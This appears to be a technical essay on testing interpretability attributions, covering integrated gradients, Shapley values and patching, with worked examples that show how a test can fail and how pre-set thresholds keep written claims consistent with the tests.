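# How to test interpretability attributions so that wrong claims fail, and keep written claims consistent with the tests

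## What an attribution says, and when a test of it can fail

An attribution is a set of numbers that assigns a model's output, or a change in it, to the model's inputs, to its internal components, or to features that researchers have found in its activations (the numbers a network computes between input and output). Attributions are among the main tools of interpretability, research that tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs. A developer might use one to see which pixels led an image classifier to its label, and a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led to a suggested diagnosis. Researchers also use attributions to find the few components in a language model that carry out a task.

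Computing attribution scores takes a few lines of code, but checking them is much harder. Nobody has a list of correct attributions for a trained network, and many natural checks would give the same result whether the claim drawn from the scores was true or false.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) gave a definition of attribution in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that is still useful. For a function F with n inputs, an attribution at the input x, relative to a baseline x′, is a list of n numbers, each giving one input's contribution to F(x). The baseline is a reference input that represents the absence of whatever might deserve credit. They argue that people who blame a cause compare the outcome with what would have happened without it, so an attribution method has to define what "without it" means. For an image classifier, a common baseline is the all-black image.

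Some methods satisfy completeness, which means the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), the output at the input x minus the output at the baseline x′. The residual is the sum of the attributions minus this difference, so a complete attribution has a residual of zero.

### How the common methods get their numbers

Gradient times input is the cheapest. The gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes as input i changes, and the method multiplies it by the input's value:

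xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ

Gradient attribution can miss an input's effect where the function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Between the baseline x = 0 and the input x = 2, f rises from 0 to 1, but it stops rising at x = 1. The gradient at 2 is therefore zero, so x gets no credit for the change even though it is the only input.

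They proposed integrated gradients as a repair. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

In exact arithmetic, this is complete if the function is continuous along the line and has a continuous gradient at all but finitely many points on it. Ordinary neural networks usually meet that condition. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a finite sum, which adds some numerical error.

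Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. If all inputs start at their baseline values and switch one at a time to their actual values, the Shapley value of input i is the change in the output when input i switches, averaged over every possible order of switching. Removing one input, often called occlusion, takes only one comparison, F(x) minus the value of F when input i is set back to its baseline value and the other inputs are unchanged.

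The remaining methods work inside the network. Activation patching runs the model on two matched prompts, say two sentences that differ in one name, and copies a component's activation from one run into the other. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the effect as

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

where a is the component's activation, δ is the difference between its activations on the two prompts, and M is a score read from the output, such as the gap between the scores of two candidate words. This is an intervention, a deliberate change made to measure its effect. It needs a separate run for every component, and *AtP* (2024) points out that a large model can have billions of them.

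Attribution patching saves compute by replacing the measured effect with a linear estimate, the gradient of M at a, multiplied by δ. Two forward passes and one backward pass then give a score for every component on a given pair of prompts. The estimate's accuracy varies a great deal. In an early comparison, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) plotted the estimates for connections between components against the exact effects and found a fairly weak correlation (R² = 0.27), with the estimates about twice the true size.

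An attribution graph traces the steps between input and output. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the candidate output words, and each edge has a weight that measures the direct effect of one node on another. *Circuit Tracing*, which introduced these graphs, computes them on a "replacement model", in which more readable components called transcoders replace the network's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks that process each token position separately. Each transcoder is trained to imitate an MLP's input-output behaviour with a small number of active features. To build the replacement model for a single prompt, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) swaps in the transcoders, adds an error term equal to the difference between each MLP's output and its transcoder's, and holds the attention patterns and normalisation denominators fixed at their values on that prompt.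 With the active features fixed as well, the model becomes linear around that input, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains. An edge weight is then the product of the source feature's output direction, the frozen network between the two features, and the target feature's input direction.

The graph doesn't show why the attention patterns came out as they did, because the method treats them as constants. A path through the replacement model is also only a hypothesis about the original model. Users of the open-source library *circuit-tracer* can check such a hypothesis with its tool for setting features to chosen values and observing the output.

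### One function, four sets of numbers

The function F = x₁² · x₂ equals 2² · 3 = 12 at the input (2, 3) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0), so the total to share out is 12.

At (2, 3), the two gradients are 2x₁x₂ = 12 and x₁² = 4. Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by its input, which gives 2 · 12 = 24 and 3 · 4 = 12, so the attribution is (24, 12).

Integrated gradients uses the straight line from baseline to input, which is (2t, 3t) as t runs from 0 to 1. The gradient for x₁ along this line is 2 · 2t · 3t = 12t², which integrates to 4. Multiplying by the change in x₁ gives an attribution of 2 · 4 = 8. The gradient for x₂ is (2t)² = 4t², which integrates to 4/3, and multiplying by the change in x₂ gives an attribution of 3 · 4/3 = 4.

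Shapley values average each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can switch. If x₁ switches first, F stays at 0 because F(2, 0) = 0, so x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 12 when it switches second. If x₂ switches first, F(0, 3) = 0, so x₂ gets 0 and x₁ gets 12. The average is (6, 6).

Removal compares 12 with F(0, 3) = 0 and with F(2, 0) = 0. Each input gets 12, so the result is (12, 12).

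Two of these answers also follow from results in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023). The paper shows that, for a product of powers of the inputs measured from the baseline, integrated gradients divides the total in proportion to the exponents, while Shapley values divide it equally among the inputs that appear. With exponents of 2 and 1 and a total of 12, integrated gradients gives (8, 4) and Shapley values give (6, 6).

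Only those two methods are complete here. Removal adds up to 24, because each input gets full credit for a product that needs both. Gradient times input adds up to 36, three times the output, because multiplying both inputs by c multiplies F by c³. For any function that scales with the k-th power in this way, gradient times input adds up to k times the output. ReLU networks without bias terms have k = 1, so gradient times input is complete for them relative to a zero baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, says that it is complete only for linear models, which is slightly too strong.

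The same example illustrates patching if we treat x₁ and x₂ as activations. Copying the zero from the baseline run into x₁ lowers the output from 12 to 0, so Δ = −12. The gradient estimate is 12 · (−2) = −24, twice the true effect. Zhang and Wang expand this kind of error into a curvature term, ½δ² times the second derivative, plus a smaller remainder. Here the second derivative in x₁ is 2x₂ = 6, so the curvature term is ½ · 4 · 6 = 12, the entire gap between the estimate and the true effect. For x₂ the estimate is 4 · (−3) = −12, which is exact because F is linear in x₂.

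A component's measured effect also depends on the direction of patching. Copying the 2 from the input run into the all-zero run leaves the output at 0, because F(2, 0) = 0, whereas patching the same component in the other direction has an effect of 12. Researchers use both directions. Zhang and Wang introduce patching as putting a clean value back into a corrupted run, while *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) shifts the clean run towards the contrasting prompt.

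Integrated gradients and gradient times input give x₁ twice as much credit as x₂, while Shapley values and removal give them equal credit. All the calculations are correct, but the methods measure different things. Gradient times input measures how the output responds to small proportional changes. Raising x₁ by 1% increases F by about 0.24, and raising x₂ by 1% increases it by 0.12. Integrated gradients adds up such responses as both inputs grow together from zero. Removal measures how much F falls when one input is set to zero and the other is kept. Setting either input to zero makes the product zero, so both get the same score.

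Researchers disagree about which split is sensible. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive for a function like x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂, where x₁ enters the product a hundred times. Sundararajan and colleagues compared the same two methods on a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, and considered the preference between them somewhat subjective. The second view seems closer to right, at least until someone specifies what the attribution is for. An engineer who wants to know what happens if a sensor fails should look at the removal figure, whatever the exponents are.

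The choice of baseline can change an attribution as much as the choice of method. Sarpong and Commey work through the example of x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients attributes one half to each input. With a baseline of (1, 0), it attributes the whole output to x₂, because x₁ no longer changes. They conclude that disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share their baseline, their path, their way of perturbing inputs and their rule for what counts as a feature's absence. They also report a study by Krishna and colleagues in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, across six methods and four tasks. Much of that disagreement may come from methods correctly computing different things, so comparing two methods is a weak test of either one.

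### What makes a test able to fail

The attribution (8, 4) passes a completeness test because 8 + 4 = 12. The test catches some errors. For example, a program that returned gradient times input under the wrong name would leave a residual of 24. But (6, 6) and (1000, −988) also pass, and so does (4, 8), which a program would return if it swapped the two inputs. The test can refute the claim that the numbers account for the whole output, but not the claim that x₁ gets twice the credit of x₂.

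The philosopher Karl Popper held that a statement is informative about reality only to the extent that it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would count against it. A claim can meet this requirement even if nobody has looked where such an observation would turn up. Popper also wanted scientists to make sincere attempts at refutation, but *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014) argues that sincerity is not enough, because others must be able to establish how good the attempt was.

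In seminar slides, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2024) says that there is evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that would probably have found it flawed if it were flawed. That probability is the severity of the test. In an earlier chapter, Mayo (2004) applies the same reasoning to errors, saying that a clean result indicates that an error is absent only if the test had a very high probability of detecting it.

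Suppose a researcher claims that a small network computes x₁² · x₂, and tests the claim with attributions at (2, 3). Two rival functions, 2x₁x₂ and x₁⁴x₂²/12, also equal 12 at that input and 0 at the baseline, so the outputs at those two points do not distinguish the three functions.

| What the network computes | Integrated gradients | Shapley values | Gradient times input | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
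| x₁² · x₂ (the claim) | (8, 4) | (6, 6) | (24, 12) | (12, 12) |
| 2x₁x₂ | (6, 6) | (6, 6) | (12, 12) | (12, 12) |
| x₁⁴x₂²/12 | (8, 4) | (6, 6) | (48, 24) | (12, 12) |

If the researcher compares the network's Shapley values with (6, 6), the claim passes whichever of the three functions the network computes. The same is true of removal. Integrated gradients would detect the first rival but not the second. Gradient times input would detect both, although it is the only one of the four methods that fails on the flat function above. It would miss any function that matched F in value and slope at (2, 3) but differed elsewhere.

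Severity is therefore always relative to a list of ways the claim could be false. In statistics, the probabilities usually come from a sampling model. A test of deterministic code or a fixed network may have no such model, so the practical substitute is to list the plausible errors and count how many would change the result.

Some philosophers reject severity as a measure of evidence. Mayo (2025) discusses an objection based on the Likelihood Principle, roughly the view that data bear on a hypothesis only through how probable the hypothesis makes them. On that view, a procedure's error rates are irrelevant once the results are in. The dispute matters little here. If a check comes out the same way whether the claim is true or false, the result is equally probable either way, and neither side would count it as evidence.

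A result that counts against the claim must also be possible in practice. A test's tolerance, the largest difference from the expected answer that it accepts, can be so wide that no realistic error would exceed it. A claim can also be so vague that any result would fit it. If the claim is only "x₁ is important", every row of the table supports it.

### Intuition in place of tests

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) criticised vague claims of this kind in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition, and that striking pictures made researchers feel they understood a model whether or not the pictures reflected it. One of their two case studies was saliency maps, which are meant to colour the parts of an image that matter to a classifier. Several methods for making these maps produced nearly the same picture after experimenters had randomised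 the network's weights, and in many cases the picture resembled the output of a plain edge detector. The maps looked right because people notice edges too, so a map that highlighted a cat's ears seemed to explain how the network recognised cats.

Leavitt and Morcos's other case study concerned single neurons that respond mainly to one class of input, such as cat faces. The intuitive claim that such neurons matter most to the network did rather badly in experiments. Switching off highly selective neurons in image classifiers hurt performance no more than switching off unselective ones. When Leavitt and Morcos trained networks under a penalty on selectivity, performance mostly didn't suffer, and some networks improved. The evidence is mixed, since they also cite a study of language models in which removing the selective neurons did more damage. But each of these experiments could have supported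 or contradicted the claim, and showing the image that most strongly activates a neuron can't test it that way.

They also show how to strengthen a claim. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (a DNN is a deep neural network) rules nothing out, because nobody can say what would count as not being the foundation. Their strongest version predicts that switching off neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. It also includes a rival prediction that if networks store features across many neurons, silencing a combined direction should do more damage than silencing single neurons. An experiment could then produce a result that counts against one of the two hypotheses.

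Their position paper uses two chosen cases, so it can't show how common the fault was, but the complaint has lasted. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, think that work on internal mechanisms does better than heatmaps, and they rate its hypotheses as weakly to moderately falsifiable. They still find that many proposed features affect several behaviours at once, or work on some inputs and fail on similar ones. In other cases, several features explain the same behaviour equally well. They imagine a translation model trained on data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. More examples from that data couldn't distinguish a neuron that fires for "doctor" from one that fires for "male", but a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor could.

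Some recent work with attribution graphs states its conditions for failure. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes Hanna and Ameisen's study of whether language models plan their rhymes. By its account, planning requires that the model predict the planned word internally before writing it and that this prediction have a causal effect on the word. Failing either condition would count against planning.

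### The code, the method and the claim

Leavitt and Morcos make their advice conditional on a researcher being able to tell whether a result comes from the method or from the system under study. The code is also worth considering separately, because a program can fail to implement the method it is named after.

A test of the code compares its output with an answer worked out some other way. Integrated gradients on F should give (8, 4), so a program that returns (4, 8) is wrong, and we can tell this without any theory about attributions. Passing the test is evidence only that the program computes integrated gradients correctly.

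A test of the method checks whether the quantity the method computes suits its use. For example, correct code for gradient times input returns 0 on the flat function above, even though the output has changed by 1. Randomising a network's weights to see whether a saliency map changes is also a test of the method.

A test of the claim examines the model, because the claim can be false even when the method and its code work correctly. For example, correct code for integrated gradients returns (6, 6) on a network that computes 2x₁x₂, but the claim that this network squares x₁ is false.

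Sundararajan and colleagues found that every empirical evaluation they could think of failed to separate faults in the attribution method from faults in the model and artefacts of altering the data. If deleting the highest-scoring pixels barely changes the output, the scores may be wrong, or the network may be reacting oddly to an image with missing pixels. They turned instead to axioms, properties that any good method should have, and argued that integrated gradients was the only path method to preserve symmetry between interchangeable inputs. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that later papers, including one of their own, gave counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove replacement claims under different axioms. Even a sound proof of this kind concerns only the method, so it can't detect a coding error such as a swapped index or establish what a particular network has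 learned.

Small functions avoid part of this difficulty. An unexpected integrated gradients result on a trained network could come from a fault in the code, the method or the claim. Anyone can work out the correct values for F on paper, so if integrated gradients returns different ones, the code is wrong.

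## Turning a sentence about a model into a testable claim

An attention head is a part of a language model that moves information between token positions. The invented claim "this attention head drives the answer" can be read in several ways, and each reading needs different evidence.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such readings using Judea Pearl's causal ladder. An associational claim describes what occurs together, an interventional claim describes what happens when someone changes something, and a counterfactual claim describes what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different.

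If a classifier can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a harmful request, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both the activations and the refusals. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say that intervening on that layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. That result doesn't show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect would hold for new prompts designed to get around refusals.

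### One loose sentence, rewritten

"Drives" is a causal word, so the invented sentence needs an intervention. Suppose the model completes sentences like "The capital of France is". Six decisions turn the sentence into a claim:

1. The target quantity is the gap between the model's score for the right capital and its score for a rival capital.
2. The input distribution is 200 randomly drawn pairs of countries, none of which the researcher used to find the head.
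3. The intervention replaces the head's output at the last token with its output on the same sentence about the other country.
4. The predicted direction is down.
5. The threshold is an average fall of 1.0, a quarter of the normal gap of 4.0.
6. The scope is this model and this form of sentence.

The claim now reads: "In this model, on sentences of the form 'The capital of X is', replacing the head's output at the last token with its output for another country lowers the gap between the two capitals' scores by at least 1.0 on average." The claim fails if the 95% confidence interval for the average fall is entirely below 1.0, such as 0.3 to 0.6. An interval entirely above 1.0, such as 1.2 to 1.5, supports it. If the interval includes 1.0, such as 0.8 to 1.3, the researcher needs more prompts.

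The new sentence claims less than the old one. For example, it doesn't imply that this head matters more than the others, which would require a comparison with them. Fresh prompts are needed because a head chosen for its large effect on one set of prompts will usually show a smaller effect on another.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) considers the objection that thresholds such as 1.0 are arbitrary and don't generalise from case to case. It replies that shared guidelines should avoid exact thresholds where the right value varies, and should instead require minimal practices and an estimate of the uncertainty where researchers can't follow them. That seems right for a whole field, but a single study can still set its own threshold, usually best based on the decision that depends on the claim. If an engineer wants to edit the head to correct wrong capitals, a useful threshold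 is the smallest fall that would change the model's top answer.

### What would refute each kind of claim

| Kind of claim | Example | A result that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting | The attributions add up to the change in output | A residual larger than the tolerance |
| Invariance | The attributions don't depend on the random seed | Two seeds whose attributions differ by more than the tolerance |
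| Ranking | Removing x₁ lowers the output more than removing x₂ | An equal or larger fall when x₂ goes |
| Causal effect | Replacing the head's output lowers the gap by at least 1.0 | An average fall clearly below 1.0 |
| Specificity | The head affects capitals but not currencies | A similar fall on sentences about currencies |
| Absence | The head has no meaningful effect on currencies | An effect clearly larger than the agreed margin |

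Writers often support one kind of claim with evidence for another. Sarpong and Commey list some causal misreadings of attributions in published work, including the idea that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's attribution. This is false for the function F = x₁² · x₂. At (2, 3), integrated gradients gives x₁ an attribution of 8, but raising x₁ from 2 to 3 takes F from 12 to 27, a change of 15. The attribution of 8 passes its accounting test, but it is not the effect of raising x₁ by one unit.

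Debugging claims combine several kinds of claim. A researcher who says a component causes a model's error usually also expects that editing the component will fix the error. Lee and colleagues think such a claim is falsifiable only if it has a stable causal unit, predictable effects from intervening on that unit, and clear criteria for success or failure.

### Claims of absence

Suppose the researcher tests the invented head on ten sentences about currencies. The gap falls by 0.3 on average, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 1.2. This is not significantly different from zero, but it doesn't show that the head has no effect on currencies, because the data are also compatible with a fall of 1.0, which was enough to count as driving the answer for capitals. Small experiments often miss real effects, so if a non-significant result were enough to claim no effect, collecting less data would make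 that claim easier to support.

An equivalence test requires evidence for the claim that an effect is absent. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest effect that would be too small to matter, say 0.25 in either direction. The claim passes only if the data rule out larger effects in both directions. To check this, the researcher computes a 90% confidence interval and confirms that it lies entirely between −0.25 and 0.25, which is equivalent to running two one-sided tests at the 5% level.

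The ten-sentence experiment fails this test. With 1,000 sentences, the 90% interval might run from 0.03 to 0.17. The effect would then be significantly different from zero but still small enough to count as negligible. These results don't conflict, because a significance test checks whether the effect is exactly zero and an equivalence test checks whether it is negligible.

A component can play a part in a model's output even when removing it has no effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a tiny network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Setting A to 0 never changes the output, because B still carries the same information. This result supports the claim "removing A alone has no effect" but not "A plays no part", since the output depends entirely on A when B is set to 0.

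### Queries, explanations and an error measure

The salmon in the title comes from a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. *The Dead Salmons* wants researchers to compare findings with those from randomised networks, and also to define more precisely what they are trying to explain. It defines an interpretability task by three choices:

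- a set of queries, meaning questions about how the network behaves, with or without interventions, and how much weight each one gets
- a class of admissible explanations, such as all the subnetworks of a model
- an error measure, which compares an explanation's answers with the network's

An explanation's score is its average error over the queries:

L(e) = average over q of D(network's answer to q, answer of e to q)

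In the tiny network, the admissible explanations are the four sets of nodes: neither node, A alone, B alone, or both. Each predicts what the network would do if every node outside the set were 0. If the only query is what the network outputs on ordinary inputs, then A alone, B alone and both together all have zero error. Preferring the smallest explanation still leaves A and B tied.

We can add a query about what happens when A is forced to 1. The network then outputs 1 even when X is 0, but the explanation "B alone" predicts 0, so that explanation is wrong. Forcing B to 1 rules out "A alone" in the same way, which leaves only the explanation with both nodes. The original query could never have refuted the claim that A is the whole circuit.

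The paper distinguishes four ways for an interpretability result to fail:

- Estimation error: the result changes with the seed, the data or the settings, or the researcher made many comparisons without correcting for them.
- Misspecification: even the best admissible explanation fits the network poorly.
- Non-identifiability: incompatible explanations fit equally well, as "A alone" and "B alone" did.
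- Mismatch: the researcher measures one quantity and makes a claim about another.

*The Dead Salmons* treats non-identifiability as the deepest of these. For someone writing up a result, though, mismatch is the first thing to check, because that only requires comparing the sentence with the code. More data won't fix a mismatch. Testing a classifier on refusal measures only whether refusal is decodable, even if the classifier decodes it perfectly from a million examples.

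*Position* (2026), a paper on causal language in interpretability, describes a related habit that it calls "validation metric substitution". Researchers support a causal claim with a faithfulness or completeness score, but don't state the assumptions under which the score would be evidence for the claim. The paper recommends that authors say in the abstract whether a claim is causal. It also recommends that they list the claim's assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if the main assumptions failed.

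A researcher can define the task and still choose queries that favour a particular explanation. *The Dead Salmons* acknowledges this and asks only that authors report the choice, so that readers can treat it as an assumption. It doesn't require papers to use the notation, as long as their authors could state the three choices if asked.

### What a paper has to report

Sarpong and Commey identify five choices that can determine the numbers a method attributes to input features. The value function defines the model's output when only some features are present. The reference is the baseline, and the path is the route from it to the input. The perturbation distribution determines which altered inputs count as nearby. The conservation rule determines what a method passes backwards through the layers. Most methods involve only some of these choices.

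The value function, which determines how missing features are handled, is easy to overlook when reporting Shapley values. Suppose a model returns x₁ and ignores x₂, but the two features are always equal in the data and average zero. If a researcher fills in a missing feature with values drawn from the data regardless of the other feature, the Shapley values at the input (2, 2) are (2, 0). If the researcher instead infers the missing feature from the one that's present, knowing x₂ reveals x₁. The Shapley values are then (1, 1), so half the credit goes to an input that the model never uses. Both calculations are correct, so "the Shapley value of x₂" is ambiguous until the author says which one was used.

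Sarpong and Commey turn these choices into a ten-item checklist:

1. the model, its training context and the exact output under study
2. what counts as a feature, and any processing of the scores for display
3. the baseline or reference distribution
4. the value function or perturbation distribution
5. the path or sampling scheme
6. the axioms that the method satisfies and those it doesn't
7. the approximation error, sample sizes and seeds
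8. the result of at least one sanity check, such as randomising the model's weights
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. the known failure modes that could apply

They offer this as a proposal, and their survey excludes mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internal workings. Most of the items still apply there, since an attribution to an attention head also needs a baseline and a defined output. The larger gap is that no item covers what result would have refuted the conclusion, so a paper could complete all ten and still conclude that "x₁ is important".

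*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities in AI models, requires developers at a minimum to state what results could have significantly changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered in advance how they would interpret the results, either publicly or with a credible third party. Interpretability papers could use the same requirement almost unchanged.

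The word "faithful" needs similar care. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness relative to a family of interventions and a tolerance ξ. Their agreement condition is

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

where Δ is the observed change in the output after an intervention and Δ̂ is the change that the attribution predicts without running it.

With a tolerance of zero, removal and integrated gradients are each faithful to F for only one of two families of interventions. The first family resets one input to zero at a time. Either reset lowers F by 12, which matches the removal scores (12, 12), while the integrated gradients scores (8, 4) are too low by 4 and 8. The second family resets both inputs together, which also lowers F by 12. The integrated gradients scores predict this fall correctly because they sum to 12, while the removal scores sum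 to 24.

Madsen and colleagues add the validity condition that training must have prepared the model for the altered states. Otherwise, the measured effect may only reflect how the model responds to unfamiliar states. This concern is reasonable, but the condition also suits the model that their company, Guide Labs, built, because its training text already included masked tokens. For ordinary language models, a strict reading would disqualify many patching experiments.

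The agreement condition is useful for any model, but a developer can satisfy it by design. Madsen and colleagues note that if a model computes its output as a sum of concept contributions, agreement for those concepts is exact. Testing agreement in such a model would check the code but reveal nothing about what the model had learned.

### Why the threshold comes first

Suppose the invented head lowers the gap by 0.6, and the researcher then sets the threshold for a meaningful effect at 0.5. The claim passes, but it would also have passed with a fall of 0.3, because the researcher could have set the threshold at 0.25. By Mayo's standard, the pass is no evidence for the claim, since the claim would probably have passed even if it were false. The same problem arises with any other setting the researcher can adjust after seeing the result.

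Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much those settings can matter. Mahale searched GPT-2 small, an early language model, for the circuit that identifies which of two named people receives something in a sentence. He or she varied seven settings, with each option taken from a published implementation, and used fixed code to turn each circuit into a short statement about where the behaviour happens and how many components it involves. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a statement.

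Two randomly chosen combinations of settings gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) was that the behaviour is in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) was that it is in the late layers. A researcher who could choose the settings after seeing the results could defend either statement.

Some of this disagreement was only about the size of the circuit. When Mahale removed size from the statements and compared circuits of equal size, the figure fell to 27.1%, still above the 20% threshold Mahale had set before the main run. The study covers one small model and one task. More than half of the combinations dropped out because no circuit met the selection rule, and this changed the mix of settings that remained.

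Mahale also drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each outcome. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) describes a similar routine. Before each measurement, the researchers archived a file of criteria along with its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. They also drafted in advance the text they would use to report a failed result, and they never lowered a threshold. All three tests in their first stage failed, and each failure determined the design of the next stage. Wording prepared in advance can go into a claim register, the file that links each written claim to its check.

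### Four bars and two small models

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), published in May 2026 by an independent researcher, shows both the value of fixed thresholds and a way around them. McCann set four numerical thresholds for a complete explanation of a small transformer. The model has 104,448 parameters and reads strings of brackets, tracking how deeply they are nested and whether they are valid. McCann applied the thresholds to one trained model, then checked whether the explanation of that model also fitted four others trained from different random starts.

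| Bar | What it measures | Threshold | Original model | Four other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Divergence between the expected answers and the model's predictions | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174, failed | Three passed, one failed |
| Parametric | Largest mean squared difference in weights after alignment | Below 0.001 | 0, passed | 0.264 to 0.298, all failed |
| Causal | Correlation between predicted and measured patching effects | Above 0.99 | 0.9996, passed | 0.52 to 0.69, all failed |
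| Predictive | Correlation between predicted and measured losses from removing components | Above 0.99 | 0.9997, passed | Same measurement as the causal bar |

McCann acknowledges that the three passes on the original model are trivial. The plan was to compare the model with a program written by hand, but McCann instead used the model's own weights, with labels for what the parts do, so the weights were bound to match.

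The plan for the causal bar was to predict effects with attribution patching. When this did badly, McCann switched to integrated gradients, whose completeness property guarantees that the prediction equals the measured effect, apart from numerical error. The threshold stayed at 0.99, but a wrong explanation could no longer make the test fail. A plan therefore has to fix the quantity and the method of predicting it, as well as the threshold.

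McCann correlated attribution patching's estimates with the measured effects of the model's ten components in each of five training runs. The correlations were −0.22, −0.19, −0.63, 0.11 and 0.59, so in three runs components with higher estimates tended to have lower measured effects. McCann's explanation is that gradients become small and noisy once training has converged, which makes them a poor guide to the effects of large changes.

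With only ten components, two unrelated lists of numbers would have a correlation beyond ±0.63 about one time in twenty. The results are therefore good evidence that attribution patching predicted the effects badly in this model, but much weaker evidence that it systematically reverses them. On Pythia-70m, a public language model with 71 million parameters, the correlation was 0.05 for attribution patching and 0.98 for integrated gradients, though that comparison used only six components and eight passages of text.

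The failures on the other four models were more useful. Those models behaved almost identically to the original, but the original's explanation predicted their internal effects poorly. McCann proposed that independently trained models compute the same function in rotated internal coordinates. To test this, McCann applied a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler features, to a model other than the one it was trained on. The autoencoder reconstructed the activations less accurately than a constant guess. After a single rotation, fitted on one batch of data, it did almost as well as on its own model. Across nine training runs of Pythia-70m, the same correction recovered 85% to 99% of the variance.

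These models are very small by current standards, and McCann never scored Pythia-70m against the four bars. McCann concedes that measuring every component would take too much computation in a model with billions of parameters, and hasn't validated a version that measures only a sample of them. The claim that the bars were set before the analysis rests on McCann's own account.

### Does exploratory work need thresholds?

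A researcher who has just noticed an odd attention head doesn't yet know what it does, so they can't name a target quantity, and any threshold would be a guess. Requiring them at this stage could discourage the exploration that produces most hypotheses. *The Dead Salmons* exempts work that aims to generate hypotheses from this requirement.

The exemption makes sense for the search, but it shouldn't cover claims that come out of it. McCann didn't set a bar for the rotation hypothesis in advance, because nobody had thought of it until the results had missed the other bars. The hypothesis became more credible when it also held on Pythia-70m, a model with a different architecture and training data. A researcher who can't run a second test can still publish the observation as exploratory. But the prompts that suggested a hypothesis can't count as a test of it, because the hypothesis was chosen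 to fit them.

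## Tests with exact answers: algebra, small functions and constructed networks

A test of attribution code needs a reference value, an expected answer obtained without running that code. If you instead save the program's first output because it looks right, the test will detect later changes to the program. But if that output was wrong, the test will keep passing as long as the mistake remains.

*Perfect Is the Enemy of Test Oracle* (Ibrahimzada, Tekinoglu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from ordinary software. A function should compute |x| · (x + 2) · (x − 2), but a misplaced bracket makes it compute |x · (x + 2) · (x − 2)|. At x = 0.5 it returns 1.875 instead of −1.875. Some tools generate tests by running an existing program and turning regularities in its behavior into expectations. From this program, such a tool would generate a test that the output is never negative, and the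 wrong answer would pass.

For polynomials, integrated gradients and Shapley values have exact answers that anyone can find with a little algebra.

### A rule for products of powers

Let M = c · x₁ᵃ · x₂ᵇ, with a baseline of zero, and let k = a + b. The gradient of M with respect to x₁ is a · M/x₁. On the straight line from the baseline to the input, both inputs equal t times their final values, so M is tᵏ times its final value and the gradient is tᵏ⁻¹ times its final value. The average of tᵏ⁻¹ as t runs from 0 to 1 is 1/k. Multiplying the average gradient by x₁ gives

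integrated gradients for x₁ = (a/k) · M

Each input's share of the product is its exponent divided by the sum of the exponents. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn derive this rule for any number of inputs.

We can find the Shapley values without calculus. The product stays at zero until its last input switches on, so that input gets all of M. Each input in the product comes last equally often across all possible orders, so Shapley values split M equally among those inputs, whatever their exponents.

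Both methods are also linear, which means that the attribution of a sum of functions is the sum of their attributions. A researcher can therefore apply the rule to a polynomial one term at a time. Take G = x₁² · x₂ + 5x₁ − 2x₂ at the input (2, 3):

| Term | Value | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁² · x₂ | 12 | (8, 4) | (6, 6) |
| 5x₁ | 10 | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| −2x₂ | −6 | (0, −6) | (0, −6) |
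| G | 16 | (18, −2) | (16, 0) |

Averaging over the two orders of switching the inputs also confirms the Shapley values. G is 10 at (2, 0) and −6 at (0, 3). Switching x₁ adds 10 when done first and 22 when done second, an average of 16. Switching x₂ subtracts 6 when done first and adds 6 when done second, an average of 0.

That zero is a coincidence, since G depends on x₂. It weakens the test, because a program that never filled in the second score might also return 0 there. At (3, 2) the Shapley values are (24, 5), so a Shapley test should include that point or one like it.

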